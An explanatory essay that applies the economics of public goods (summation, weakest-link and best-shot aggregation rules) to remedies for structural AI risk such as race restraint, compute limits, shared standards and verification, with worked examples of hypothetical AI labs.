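# Summation, weakest-link and best-shot remedies for structural AI risk

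## Structural AI risk and the three ways contributions to a public good combine

Structural AI risk is danger that arises from the incentives and environment in which people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and that would remain even if any one actor behaved better. The usual example is a race in which several companies or states each want to be first with a powerful system, and each cuts some testing to keep up. A company that stops cutting tests falls behind while the others carry on. Proposed remedies include shared safety research, limits on the computing power used for AI systems, and technical ways to check that everyone keeps to an agreement.

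Most of these remedies would benefit people who did nothing to supply them. Economists call such things public goods and have studied for decades who contributes to them. That depends partly on how contributions combine. Some goods grow with everyone's total effort, others are only as strong as the smallest contribution, and others need only one capable supplier.

### Accident, misuse and structure

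The idea of structural risk from AI owes most to the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), whose *Thinking About Risks From AI* objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, usually with malice, for instance by faking a video to cause political disruption. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories concern the last step in a chain of causes, so they suggest remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit, restricting the technology or making the engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to examine earlier causes too, including how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects what they do with the technology.

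Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped start and widen the war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but nobody had misused the trains, and they ran as designed. AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

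The structural view differs from the misuse and accident views in assuming that reforming any one agent will often make almost no difference to the danger. Danger from misuse or accident drops if a malicious user's motives change or a careless engineer becomes more patient. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

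Their main example from AI itself is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

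The case supports the general claim only in part. One engineer who insisted on keeping the brake on might well have saved that life, but could not have changed the pressure, which would also have affected the next team and probably other firms. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective on a risk, so one event can be partly an accident and partly structural. On that reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

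Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, use the term more strictly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system. They leave these risks out of their technical safety plan because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply.

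In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, tied for the highest average severity. The panel put the chance of it causing a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic mitigations", the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. These figures summarise opinion and are not measured frequencies. Three of the five most severe risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations, but competitive dynamics did not, so the panel seems to think that remedies would help here.

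### Why the remedies tend to be public goods

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples. An oil reserve has neither property. One person's use of a satellite network leaves no less for others, but its owner can shut people out. It is hard to keep fishing boats away from ocean fish, but every catch leaves fewer fish for others.

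A lower chance of AI catastrophe is a public good, like a stable climate. If a dangerous race slows down, people in Peru become safer along with people in California, and nobody can withhold that safety from a country that refused to help. But each contributor bears its own costs. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety.

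The word "tend" is needed, though. Computing power, money and skilled researchers are ordinary private goods, even when they go into safety work. Some safety tools are also easy to keep secret, and a state may prefer to do so if the tools give it an edge over rivals.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to supply it. Suppose that ten developers could each spend $1 million on safety research that all ten can use, and that every million spent saves each of them $300,000 in expected losses. The group saves $3 million for each million spent. But the developer that spends it saves only $300,000, so it is $700,000 worse off than if it had kept its money, whatever the other nine do. If all ten think this way, none of them spends anything.

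That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. If all ten developers spent their $1 million, each would be $2 million better off than if none did, but each would then have a reason to stop spending.

Racing can be an equilibrium in the same sense, even when the racers stand to lose everything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Two firms push capabilities forward while safety advances at a slower, fixed rate. Once capabilities run ahead of safety, the firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end profits for both, and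 the risk tends to grow with the gap. When this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with each other and with safety never settle into permanent joint restraint. Faster safety progress doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, even if safety moves almost as fast as capabilities can. The result is discouraging because the firms share the danger and both know about it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that unilateral action cannot deal with many significant AI risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise favours coalitions over single companies or countries in many cases. This looks right for restraint in a race, but how many actors need to act depends on the remedy. A developer that only becomes more careful leaves its rivals' incentives roughly unchanged, but one that invents and shares a cheap way to check its rivals'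 conduct may change the incentives of all of them.

### Three ways to add up contributions

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the total of what everyone gave. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked what happens when contributions combine in some other way. He called the rule for combining them a "social composition function"; a plainer name is "aggregation rule".

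Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, a low-lying island threatened by a rising sea. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dike along her own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island. An islander with a three-metre dike next to a neighbour's one-metre dike therefore has one metre of protection, and the other two metres of her dike are wasted.

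Write xᵢ for the contribution of actor i, and X for the amount of the good that everyone then enjoys. The three basic rules are these:

| Rule | Formula | X if the contributions are 2, 5 and 9 | Whose extra unit raises X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = Σ xᵢ | 16 | Anyone's |
| Weakest-link | X = min xᵢ | 2 | Only the smallest contributor's |
| Best-shot | X = max xᵢ | 9 | Only the largest contributor's |

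Cutting carbon emissions is a summation good, because the climate responds to the world's total emissions. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease survives in whichever country does least to stop it. Defence against an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful mission is enough. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) takes these examples from the economist Scott Barrett.

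Many real goods fall between the three. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the 1983 paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, so that X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Under summation, every weight is one. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. If the weights decline more gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, economists call the good weaker-link, because the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. If the larger contributions have the heavier weights, the good is better-shot.

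Hirshleifer's main result was that people undersupply the good less under weakest-link than under summation, and more under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, give the same ordering for free riding. Under weakest-link, an islander who skimps on her dike floods her own land, so she can't free ride on her neighbors' dikes. Under best-shot, only the largest effort counts, so everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else to make it.

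The good news about weakest-link goods depends on conditions that matter a lot for AI. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two players each receive a benefit of 2 if both contribute, and contributing costs 1. Each player comes out ahead by 1 if both contribute, but a player who contributes alone loses 1. Both contributing is therefore an equilibrium, but so is neither contributing, because nobody gains by being the only contributor. Hirshleifer's argument assumes that people reach the best available equilibrium. In the 1985 correction, they settle at the highest level that both are willing to match.

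That is plausible for neighbours who want about the same protection and expect each other to build. It is less plausible for rival AI developers, who may want different amounts of safety and have reasons to doubt each other. Brooks also considers an islander who values protection too little to build at all. The neighbour then gives up too, and on the standard account the island gets no dike. So the weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free ride, but it lets one unwilling or distrustful member lower everyone's protection.

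Brooks objects that the island is a poor example of the rule it made famous. An islander could also build a dike along the boundary with her neighbour's land and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. This is wasteful, since on a square island with two owners it takes five side-lengths of dike to protect both plots this way, against four for the whole coast. But if she does it, the two owners can have different amounts of protection, and the minimum formula no longer holds. Anyone who calls an AI remedy weakest-link should likewise check whether each party could protect itself separately. A company can harden its own computers against AI-assisted attacks, which is a kind of inner dike. It is harder to see what a country could build to protect itself from an AI catastrophe that started elsewhere and spread.

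### How the idea reached AI

In a 2016 post on the website AI Impacts, Wulfsohn applied Barrett's classification of global public goods to parts of the problem of safe superintelligence, placing the technical problems in one class and restraint by governments in another. He was writing about a future in which governments lead AI development, which was not the case then and mostly isn't now. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) summarised a review written with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They asked whether each AI problem depends mainly on a single actor or needs many to contribute, along with the older questions of whether anyone can be excluded from the good and whether use depletes it.

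In a 2025 report, Blomquist and colleagues applied all three rules to AI safety, calling them aggregate effort, weakest link and single best-shot. The report, a collaboration that included the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives each rule a short paragraph, and its main product is a research agenda. Blomquist and colleagues do point out that if a safety measure cannot work without international coordination, effort directed mainly at individual firms is wasted, and so is a treaty about something one organisation could do alone. Anyone who proposes a remedy for structural AI risk therefore has to work out which aggregation rule it follows, which developers and states will contribute unprompted, and which others someone must bring in for it to work.

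## How to tell which rule a remedy follows

Remedies for the same problem can follow different aggregation rules, so each remedy has to be classified separately. The polio vaccine was a best-shot good. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed one in the United States, a private American charity paid for the research, and health workers now use the vaccines all over the world. Eradicating polio, however, is a weakest-link good. Barrett, the economist whose examples Wulfsohn borrowed, discusses both cases in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

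AI remedies need the same care. The order of the steps below matters because it is hard to count the actors who could break a remedy without first identifying which part they would break.

1. Split the remedy into stages, such as invention, adoption and enforcement.
2. For each stage, ask what happens to the result if one actor does more or less.
3. Count the capable actors, meaning those with the means to supply the stage or to break it.
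4. Ask whether the stage means supplying something or refraining from something.
5. Ask whether anyone gains privately by falling short.
6. Check for thresholds, and for rules that lie between the three basic ones.

### Stages, and what one actor can change

The stages of a remedy need not all follow the same rule. For example, a shared test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon involves four stages. Somebody has to devise the test, developers and governments have to settle on one version of it, every developer has to run it and hold back any model that fails, and somebody has to check that they did.

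You can find the rule for a stage by imagining that one actor's effort changes while everyone else's stays the same. If the best laboratory works harder on devising the test, everyone gets a better test, but if the tenth-best laboratory gives up, it makes little difference. This stage therefore looks roughly best-shot, though it's harder to say whether safety research in general does. Running the test follows a different rule, because if one developer skips it and releases a dangerous model, nine others can't undo the harm by testing their own models more thoroughly.

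Considering both increases and decreases in effort helps identify the rule. An extra unit from the largest contributor raises the amount supplied under both summation and best-shot, so it can't distinguish them. Cutting a small contributor's effort can, because it reduces the amount supplied under summation but not under best-shot. Summation also differs from weakest-link in that any other contributor can make up a shortfall.

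Some stages also have to last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. President Trump rescinded it. A test may need to be devised only once, but it has to be run for as long as the danger lasts, and a country that does well this year may become the weakest link after its next election.

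### Counting the capable actors

Barrett writes about countries. Eradicating a disease involves nearly all of them, but few AI remedies do. Ben Harack, who later worked on the 2025 report by Blomquist and colleagues, defines weakest-link goods in Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* as those that need every member of a population. But for AI and other new technologies, he asks for the participation of "every major player", which could mean a handful of companies and governments. Liu and Sandler (2024), in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation*, found that the effect of group size on the supply of a public good depends on the rule for combining contributions.

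For a weakest-link stage, it helps to count the actors who could break it. The count can differ a lot between two limits that sound alike. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, but if one of them publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with suitable computers can run it. Far fewer actors could therefore break a limit on training than a limit on use. Both counts rise as computing gets cheaper.

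For a best-shot stage, one should count the actors who could supply it, including coalitions. Probably no single country would have gained enough from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, or ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, to build it alone, so groups of countries paid for them jointly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project on the same model. It would have its own computing power and engineers, recruit leading experts, and study AI developers' models by agreement with the developers. The world might need only one such project, but its resources would be the sum of its members' contributions. A best-shot stage can therefore contain a summation problem, in which each member is tempted to let the others pay.

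Some actors may be willing to do their part but unable to. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help contain it. That government fell in 1991, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* suggests that eradication would probably have been impossible after that. The AI equivalent might be a government that wants to monitor the data centres on its territory but has nobody who knows how. Threatening it with penalties would be pointless, but lending it engineers might work.

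### Supplying, refraining and Barrett's five classes

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) describes five classes of global public good, three of which are the basic aggregation rules under other names. The table follows the version Wulfsohn reproduced for AI Impacts (2016), but leaves out some examples.

| Class | Supply depends on | Examples | Do countries need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
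|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort (best-shot) | The best effort, by one country or a group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Yes, if a group supplies it | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort (summation) | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes |
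| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers and for cars | No | No, but enough countries must take part |

Mutual restraint and coordination are not aggregation rules in Hirshleifer's sense. Mutual restraint describes the kind of act that a good depends on, but not how those acts combine. Burning less coal is restraint, and its effect depends on the total reduction across countries. The taboo on using nuclear weapons is also restraint, but one state could end it. A restraint stage therefore needs one label for the act and another for the rule.

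Labelling an act as restraint or supply is still useful, because restraint has a limit. A developer that already trains no dangerous models can't train fewer to make up for a rival that does, whereas someone who supplies money or research can usually supply more. Restraint therefore tends to follow the weakest-link rule wherever one breach causes most of the damage.

Barrett's answer on cost sharing may not carry over to AI. Nuclear weapons are expensive, so a country that goes without them saves money, even if it feels less secure, but a developer that holds back a profitable model loses revenue. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, may be a better guide than non-proliferation. From 1990 it compensated developing countries for the agreed extra costs of cutting the chemicals that destroy ozone, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An AI limit that requires some parties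 to give up much more than others might need both compensation and trade restrictions.

Coordination remedies are the easy ones. Once most pilots and air traffic controllers speak English to each other, a pilot who insists on another language mainly causes trouble for himself. Choosing one version of the biological-weapons test could work the same way if the versions cost about the same to run. If one version is much cheaper or suits one company's models, companies will compete over which one to adopt.

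### Who gains by falling short

Parties at a weakest-link stage may or may not have an incentive to defect. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives a test. Suppose every country except one has eliminated a disease. If the last country would gain by eliminating it too, because it could then stop vaccinating, eradication is a coordination problem. If it would not gain, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating although all would do better if all cooperated. Barrett thinks smallpox was a coordination problem, though some poor countries could not afford their share.

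We can apply the same reasoning to AI by asking what the last developer would do if all the others ran the biological-weapons test. If its customers or insurers insist on a certificate, it will probably join. If skipping the test gets its model to market two months early, it has a reason to stay out, and the agreement will need enforcement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes states with a similar reason to stay out: each benefits when others restrict dangerous AI but would like to keep its own advantage. De Neufville and Baum also distinguish AI problems where individual and collective interests converge from those where they diverge.

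Developers can take too much risk even when a disaster would ruin them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a leader and a follower racing to build artificial general intelligence, where a failed system would ruin both. In the model, I is the leader's investment, D is what each would lose in a catastrophe, and π is the probability that the system works safely. If the winner takes everything, a leader that counts only its own losses will deploy once the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. For the two together, the threshold is (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, because both lose D in a catastrophe. With an investment of 10, a loss of 100 each and a 90% chance of safety, the leader deploys for any prize above about 22, but the threshold for the two together is about 33. For prizes between those values, a leader that weighs its own losses correctly still deploys when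 the two together would be better off waiting.

### Thresholds and the rules in between

Barrett also distinguishes goods by whether they can be supplied in small amounts. A continuous good, such as a lower concentration of carbon dioxide, grows a little with each contribution. A discrete good, such as knowledge of how to make a vaccine, comes only in whole units. A binary good, such as the eradication of a disease, is either supplied in full or not at all. Discrete and binary goods are usually easier to supply, because everyone can see what the last contribution achieves.

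Any aggregation rule can also have a threshold. If ten countries each pay for part of a research computer, their payments add up, but the computer may be useless until it reaches a certain size. A compute limit may have a different kind of threshold, if only models trained beyond some amount can do serious harm. Nobody knows where that threshold is, and Carlsson, Ek and Lange found experimentally in *All It Takes Is One* that uncertainty about a threshold is particularly damaging under the weakest-link rule, because others cannot make up for one person's low contribution.

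Arce and Sandler (2001) write in *Transnational public goods* that pure weakest-link and best-shot goods are uncommon in international affairs. They expect the milder forms, weaker-link and better-shot, to be more relevant, and illustrate each with two countries, one contributing one unit and the other nothing. In the weaker-link example, each country gets a benefit of 2. Another unit raises the benefit to 4 if it comes from the idle country, but only to 3 if it comes from the active one. In the better-shot example, the benefit starts at 4 and rises to 6 if the idle country adds a unit, or to 7 if the active one does.

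Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, put the whole family into one formula, extending earlier work by Cornes:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, xᵢ is a contribution and X is the amount supplied. The weight βᵢ lets one actor's unit count for more than another's, and ρ (any number except zero) sets how well large contributions can make up for small ones. When ρ is 1, the formula gives a weighted sum. The good is weaker-link when ρ is below 1 and better-shot when ρ is above 1. The formula approaches the pure weakest-link rule as ρ goes to minus infinity and the pure best-shot rule as ρ goes to plus infinity.

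The table illustrates this with the contributions 2, 5 and 9 from the previous section. It gives each actor a weight of one third, so X is a kind of average. The last three columns show how much X rises if one actor adds a unit.

| ρ | Rule | X | Extra unit from the 2 | Extra unit from the 5 | Extra unit from the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | Weakest-link | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Weaker-link | 3.70 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
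| 1 | Equally weighted sum | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Better-shot | 6.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Plus infinity | Best-shot | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody can measure ρ for an AI treaty, but the formula suggests asking how much of the good would remain if one actor contributed nothing. Weaker-link remedies can differ in this respect. When ρ is negative, a single zero brings X down to zero, however much the others give. When ρ is between 0 and 1, some of the good survives. With ρ at one half, for instance, X falls from 4.91 to 3.05 if the smallest contributor stops.

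### Why published classifications of AI disagree

The published AI classifications seem at first to contradict each other. Wulfsohn's post for AI Impacts classifies the technical problem of making superintelligence safe as single best effort, like asteroid defence. He puts sharing its benefits under mutual restraint, because that depends on governments not seizing them for their own side. Harack says that AI may create weakest-link risks. Blomquist and colleagues assign aggregate effort to the joint development of safety assessment standards, weakest link to monitoring AI in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy it, and best shot to formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement).

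Much of the disagreement arises because the sources discuss different stages of a remedy. Wulfsohn's technical problem and formal verification both concern invention, where one good solution may serve everyone. Harack asks who could cause a catastrophe, which concerns adoption and enforcement. Different stages may also explain why Blomquist and colleagues call monitoring weakest-link, whereas Arce and Sandler, writing about treaties in general, call verification better-shot and enforcement weaker-link. One country with good satellites can watch many others from outside, but if inspectors have to enter a building, each host can refuse to let them in.

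People also disagree about whether a safe superintelligence could protect everybody from unsafe ones built later. If it could, and a careful developer built one first, safety would be close to best-shot. If an unsafe system anywhere could still cause a catastrophe, the careful developer would have protected nobody, and safety would be closer to weakest-link. Both views can even start from the premise that the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to stop all later ones, with best-shot proponents imagining that it is safe and weakest-link proponents that it isn't.

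A race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests a way to combine firms' safety levels. Each firm's capability sets how fast it could go without precautions, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1 that slows it down. The fastest firm wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster depends only on the winner's safety. Suppose three firms choose 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the most careful firm is capable enough to win despite its precautions, the level that counts is 0.9. If the firms are equally capable, it is 0.2, because the least careful firm is the fastest. The rule is neither the minimum nor the maximum, but a close race pushes the result towards the minimum.

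Suppose that no developer wins outright, and that a failure by any of them would be fatal. This case is closer to summation, though people tend to call it weakest-link. If ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%, nearly the sum of the ten. A developer that halves its own risk lowers the total by about half a percentage point, even if the other nine do nothing. Under a pure weakest-link rule, it would not lower the total at all. If one developer is much more reckless than the rest, most of the danger comes from that one, but the others still reduce the total risk by being careful.

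A remedy follows the pure weakest-link rule only if something finds the weakest point. On Hirshleifer's island, that was the sea, which would flood in over the lowest dike. With AI, it might be a thief looking for the worst-guarded copy of a model, or a developer looking for the laxest regulator.

It is doubtful that safety standards belong under aggregate effort, because AI developers may be able to move to places with lighter rules. Blomquist and colleagues compare standards to the regulation of ozone-destroying chemicals, but they also warn of this "regulatory flight". Suppose ten jurisdictions each have a safety standard of 2 on some scale, and nine raise it to 8. The sum goes from 20 to 74. But if a developer can move to the tenth jurisdiction at no cost and still sell everywhere, the standard that binds it is still 2.

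A remedy is not weakest-link just because companies can move abroad to escape it. When one country taxes carbon, some heavy industry moves abroad and emissions rise there, which Barrett calls trade leakage. The climate still responds to total emissions, so the tax still helps, though less than it seemed to. Standards against biased hiring software may work the same way, because the harm grows with the number of people the software screens. Standards against catastrophe are weakest-link if one reckless project is enough to cause it and the developers who move are the ones that most needed the standard.

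Writing and improving a standard is an aggregate-effort task, because many experts each add something. Adopting the standard is a weaker-link task, and it gets closer to weakest-link as it becomes easier for developers to move to the least strict jurisdiction. If nine of ten jurisdictions adopt the standard, they can reduce this effect by refusing to admit products that don't meet it, wherever the developer is based. The tenth jurisdiction would then matter mainly to developers who could do without the other nine markets.

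### Eight remedies, sorted

The table applies the procedure to eight remedies. The entries for research, compute limits and verification are provisional because they depend on details that take longer to examine.

| Remedy | Stage | Rule | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Finding and publishing methods | Summation for many small advances, better-shot for a breakthrough | Developers, universities and institutes with access to capable models |
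| Joint AI Safety Project | Building and running it | Best-shot, with summation among the members | A coalition with enough computing power and the leading developers' consent |
| Common assessment standard | Choosing a version | Coordination | Leading developers and the regulators of large markets |
| Common assessment standard | Applying it | Weaker-link, or weakest-link if moving is cheap | Every jurisdiction that could host a leading developer |
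| Government monitoring | Watching AI development at home | Weaker-link to weakest-link | Every government with large data centres on its territory |
| Compute limit | Staying below it | Mutual restraint, weakest-link, with a threshold | Everyone with enough chips to exceed it |
| Verification technology | Inventing it | Best-shot or better-shot | A few well-funded engineering groups |
| Verification technology | Letting others use it on one's own hardware | Weakest-link | Every party to the agreement that has relevant hardware |
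| Protecting model weights from theft | Securing each copy | Weakest-link among comparable models | Every company that holds one |
| Sharing AI's benefits | Not seizing them | Mutual restraint, mostly by the leader | Whoever controls the most capable systems |

Some mistakes in a table like this are easy to spot. A stage labeled weakest-link is probably weaker-link or a sum if one actor has dropped out and the rest still get most of the benefit, or if careful actors could each build the equivalent of Brooks's inner dike. If a stage labeled best-shot has been supplied but nobody is safer, the table most likely omits an adoption stage. If a good labeled summation keeps losing its gains to the least willing participant, something is exploiting the weakest point, as happens with a weakest-link good.

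Using one label for a whole field is also a warning sign. Governments that treated all of AI safety as a weakest-link problem would spend nothing on research that a few laboratories could do by themselves, while treating it all as best-shot would lead them to neglect every rival of the best laboratory.

The hardest mistake to notice is treating something as a public good when some of the capable actors don't want it. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) argues that Barrett stretches his framework to cover things like a ban on cloning for medical purposes, though it is unclear how many people have any opinion on the subject. Anomaly thinks Barrett confuses outcomes that people collectively desire with outcomes that a moral theory calls desirable. A government that sees a compute limit as a way to preserve its rival's lead doesn't regard the limit as a benefit it could enjoy without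 contributing, and it would not supply the limit under any aggregation rule. The other actors would have to change the terms before it would help them to work out which rule the limit follows.

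## Calculating who will contribute and who needs to

The rule a remedy follows determines whose effort matters. Whether those actors will make the effort depends on what each would gain from success and give up to make the effort. The economist Varian combines these in a short model in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He had in mind programmers and system administrators who together keep a computer system running, but the algebra is the same for AI developers trying to avoid a catastrophe.

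### The model and three labs

Actor i makes an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit. The efforts combine into F, which is their sum, their minimum or their maximum, depending on the rule. P(F) is the chance of success. It rises with F, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. If success is worth vᵢ to actor i, its expected payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

As an example with invented figures, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). The chance of success is then zero with no effort, 63% with one unit and 95% with three. Suppose three AI labs, A, B and C, each pay 1 per unit of effort and value success at 20, 10 and 2 respectively. C might be a small lab with little to lose, or one whose leaders doubt the danger.

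A lab acting alone adds effort until the benefit of adding more falls to its unit cost, cᵢ. Extra effort raises the chance of success at the rate e^(−F), which is worth vᵢe^(−F) to lab i, so the lab stops at F = ln(vᵢ/cᵢ). This limit depends only on the lab's benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ, and if effort reaches it, the chance of success is 1 − cᵢ/vᵢ.

| Lab | Value of success | Own limit | Chance of success at that limit |
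|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.00 | 95% |
| B | 10 | 2.30 | 90% |
| C | 2 | 0.69 | 50% |

The benchmark is the joint optimum, the efforts that maximize the sum of the three payoffs. It excludes everyone outside the labs, so a government that cared about the public would want more effort.

### What each rule predicts

Under summation, A ends up contributing everything. Suppose B starts by supplying its limit of 2.30. A wants a total of 3.00, so it adds about 0.7. The total now exceeds B's limit, so B cuts back and A makes up the difference, until B supplies nothing. C never contributes. Varian shows that, in general, the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio sets the total and all the others free ride.

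The three values add up to 32, so the joint optimum is to continue effort until 32e^(−F) = 1. That gives a total effort of 3.47 and a 96.9% chance of success, compared with 95% in equilibrium. Free riding harms the group surprisingly little here because A has most of the stake. If sixteen labs each valued success at 2, the total stake and the optimum would be the same, but total effort in equilibrium would be only 0.69, giving a 50% chance of success. Free riding under summation does the most damage when many actors each have a small stake.

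The unrealistic result that A does everything comes from assuming a constant unit cost. If effort gets more expensive as a lab does more of it, so that x units cost x²/2, all three labs contribute. A still supplies most of the effort, at about 1.58 units, while B supplies about 0.79 and C about 0.16. The chance of success is about 92%.

Under weakest-link, each lab matches the others up to its own limit, so any amount from zero to 0.69 is an equilibrium if all three labs supply it. The best of these equilibria, 0.69, gives a 50% chance of success and depends on C, the lab with the lowest benefit-cost ratio.

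The joint optimum is also lower than under summation, because every unit of F now needs a unit from each lab and costs the group 3. The optimum is where 32e^(−x) = 3, so each lab contributes 2.37 and the chance of success is 90.6%. In the best equilibrium, the chance of success is about 40 percentage points lower.

Under best-shot, one lab does all the work, but it doesn't have to be A. If A supplies 3.00, the others have no reason to contribute. But suppose B supplies 2.30, which makes success 90% likely. A then gets 18 without contributing. To do the job itself, A would have to supply the full 3.00 from scratch, for a payoff of 19 − 3.00, or about 16. So A leaves the job to B, and B keeps doing it because it would get nothing if it stopped. C can't end up as the supplier, because A and B would both rather do the work than accept a 50% chance of success.

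Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation, with the actor that has the highest benefit-cost ratio again the only contributor. The joint optimum is the same, with one lab supplying 3.47. But the equilibria differ in this example, because A could top up B's effort for 0.69 under summation, while a top-up is worthless under best-shot. Varian's statement holds if one actor values success much more than the rest. If A values success at 20, B can be the sole supplier under best-shot only if it values success at more than about 5.

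| Rule | Equilibrium | Chance of success | Joint optimum | Chance at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | A supplies 3.00 | 95% | A total of 3.47 | 96.9% |
| Weakest-link | Each supplies the same, at most 0.69 | 50% at best | 2.37 from each lab | 90.6% |
| Best-shot | A supplies 3.00, or B supplies 2.30 | 95% or 90% | 3.47 from one lab | 96.9% |

When there are two possible suppliers, each can also wait for the other, leaving nobody to supply the good for a while. *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studied computer users with unequal costs and losses. In its best-shot equilibrium, one user protects the network and the rest free ride. If users start from random levels of protection, they become less likely to reach this equilibrium as their number grows. A user who makes a binding announcement that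 they will do nothing may prompt another to act. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) found that identical users all keep switching between protecting and free riding, and concluded that best-shot goods have the most to gain from a coordinator.

### Adding more labs

Suppose a fourth lab, D, joins the other three. Under summation, if D values success at 40, it takes over all the work and the chance of success rises to 97.5%. If D values success at 1.25, nothing changes. Under weakest-link, D makes no difference if it values success at 40, but if it values success at 1.25, the chance of success in the best equilibrium falls from 50% to 20%. A larger group is likely to include both a more willing and a less willing member, so Varian concludes that as the group grows, reliability rises under summation and falls under weakest-link.

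Under best-shot, even the keen version of D might not contribute. If B is already supplying 2.30, D gets 36 by contributing nothing and about 35.3 by supplying more than B.

Identical labs behave differently from unequal ones. If ten labs each value success at 10, the best equilibrium gives a 90% chance of success under both summation and weakest-link. That is the optimum for weakest-link, but the optimum for summation is 99%. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than summation goods. With A, B and C the ordering reverses, and the weakest-link good falls far short of its optimum. AI developers and states differ a lot in what they think they have to lose, so I expect the three unequal labs to be the better guide.

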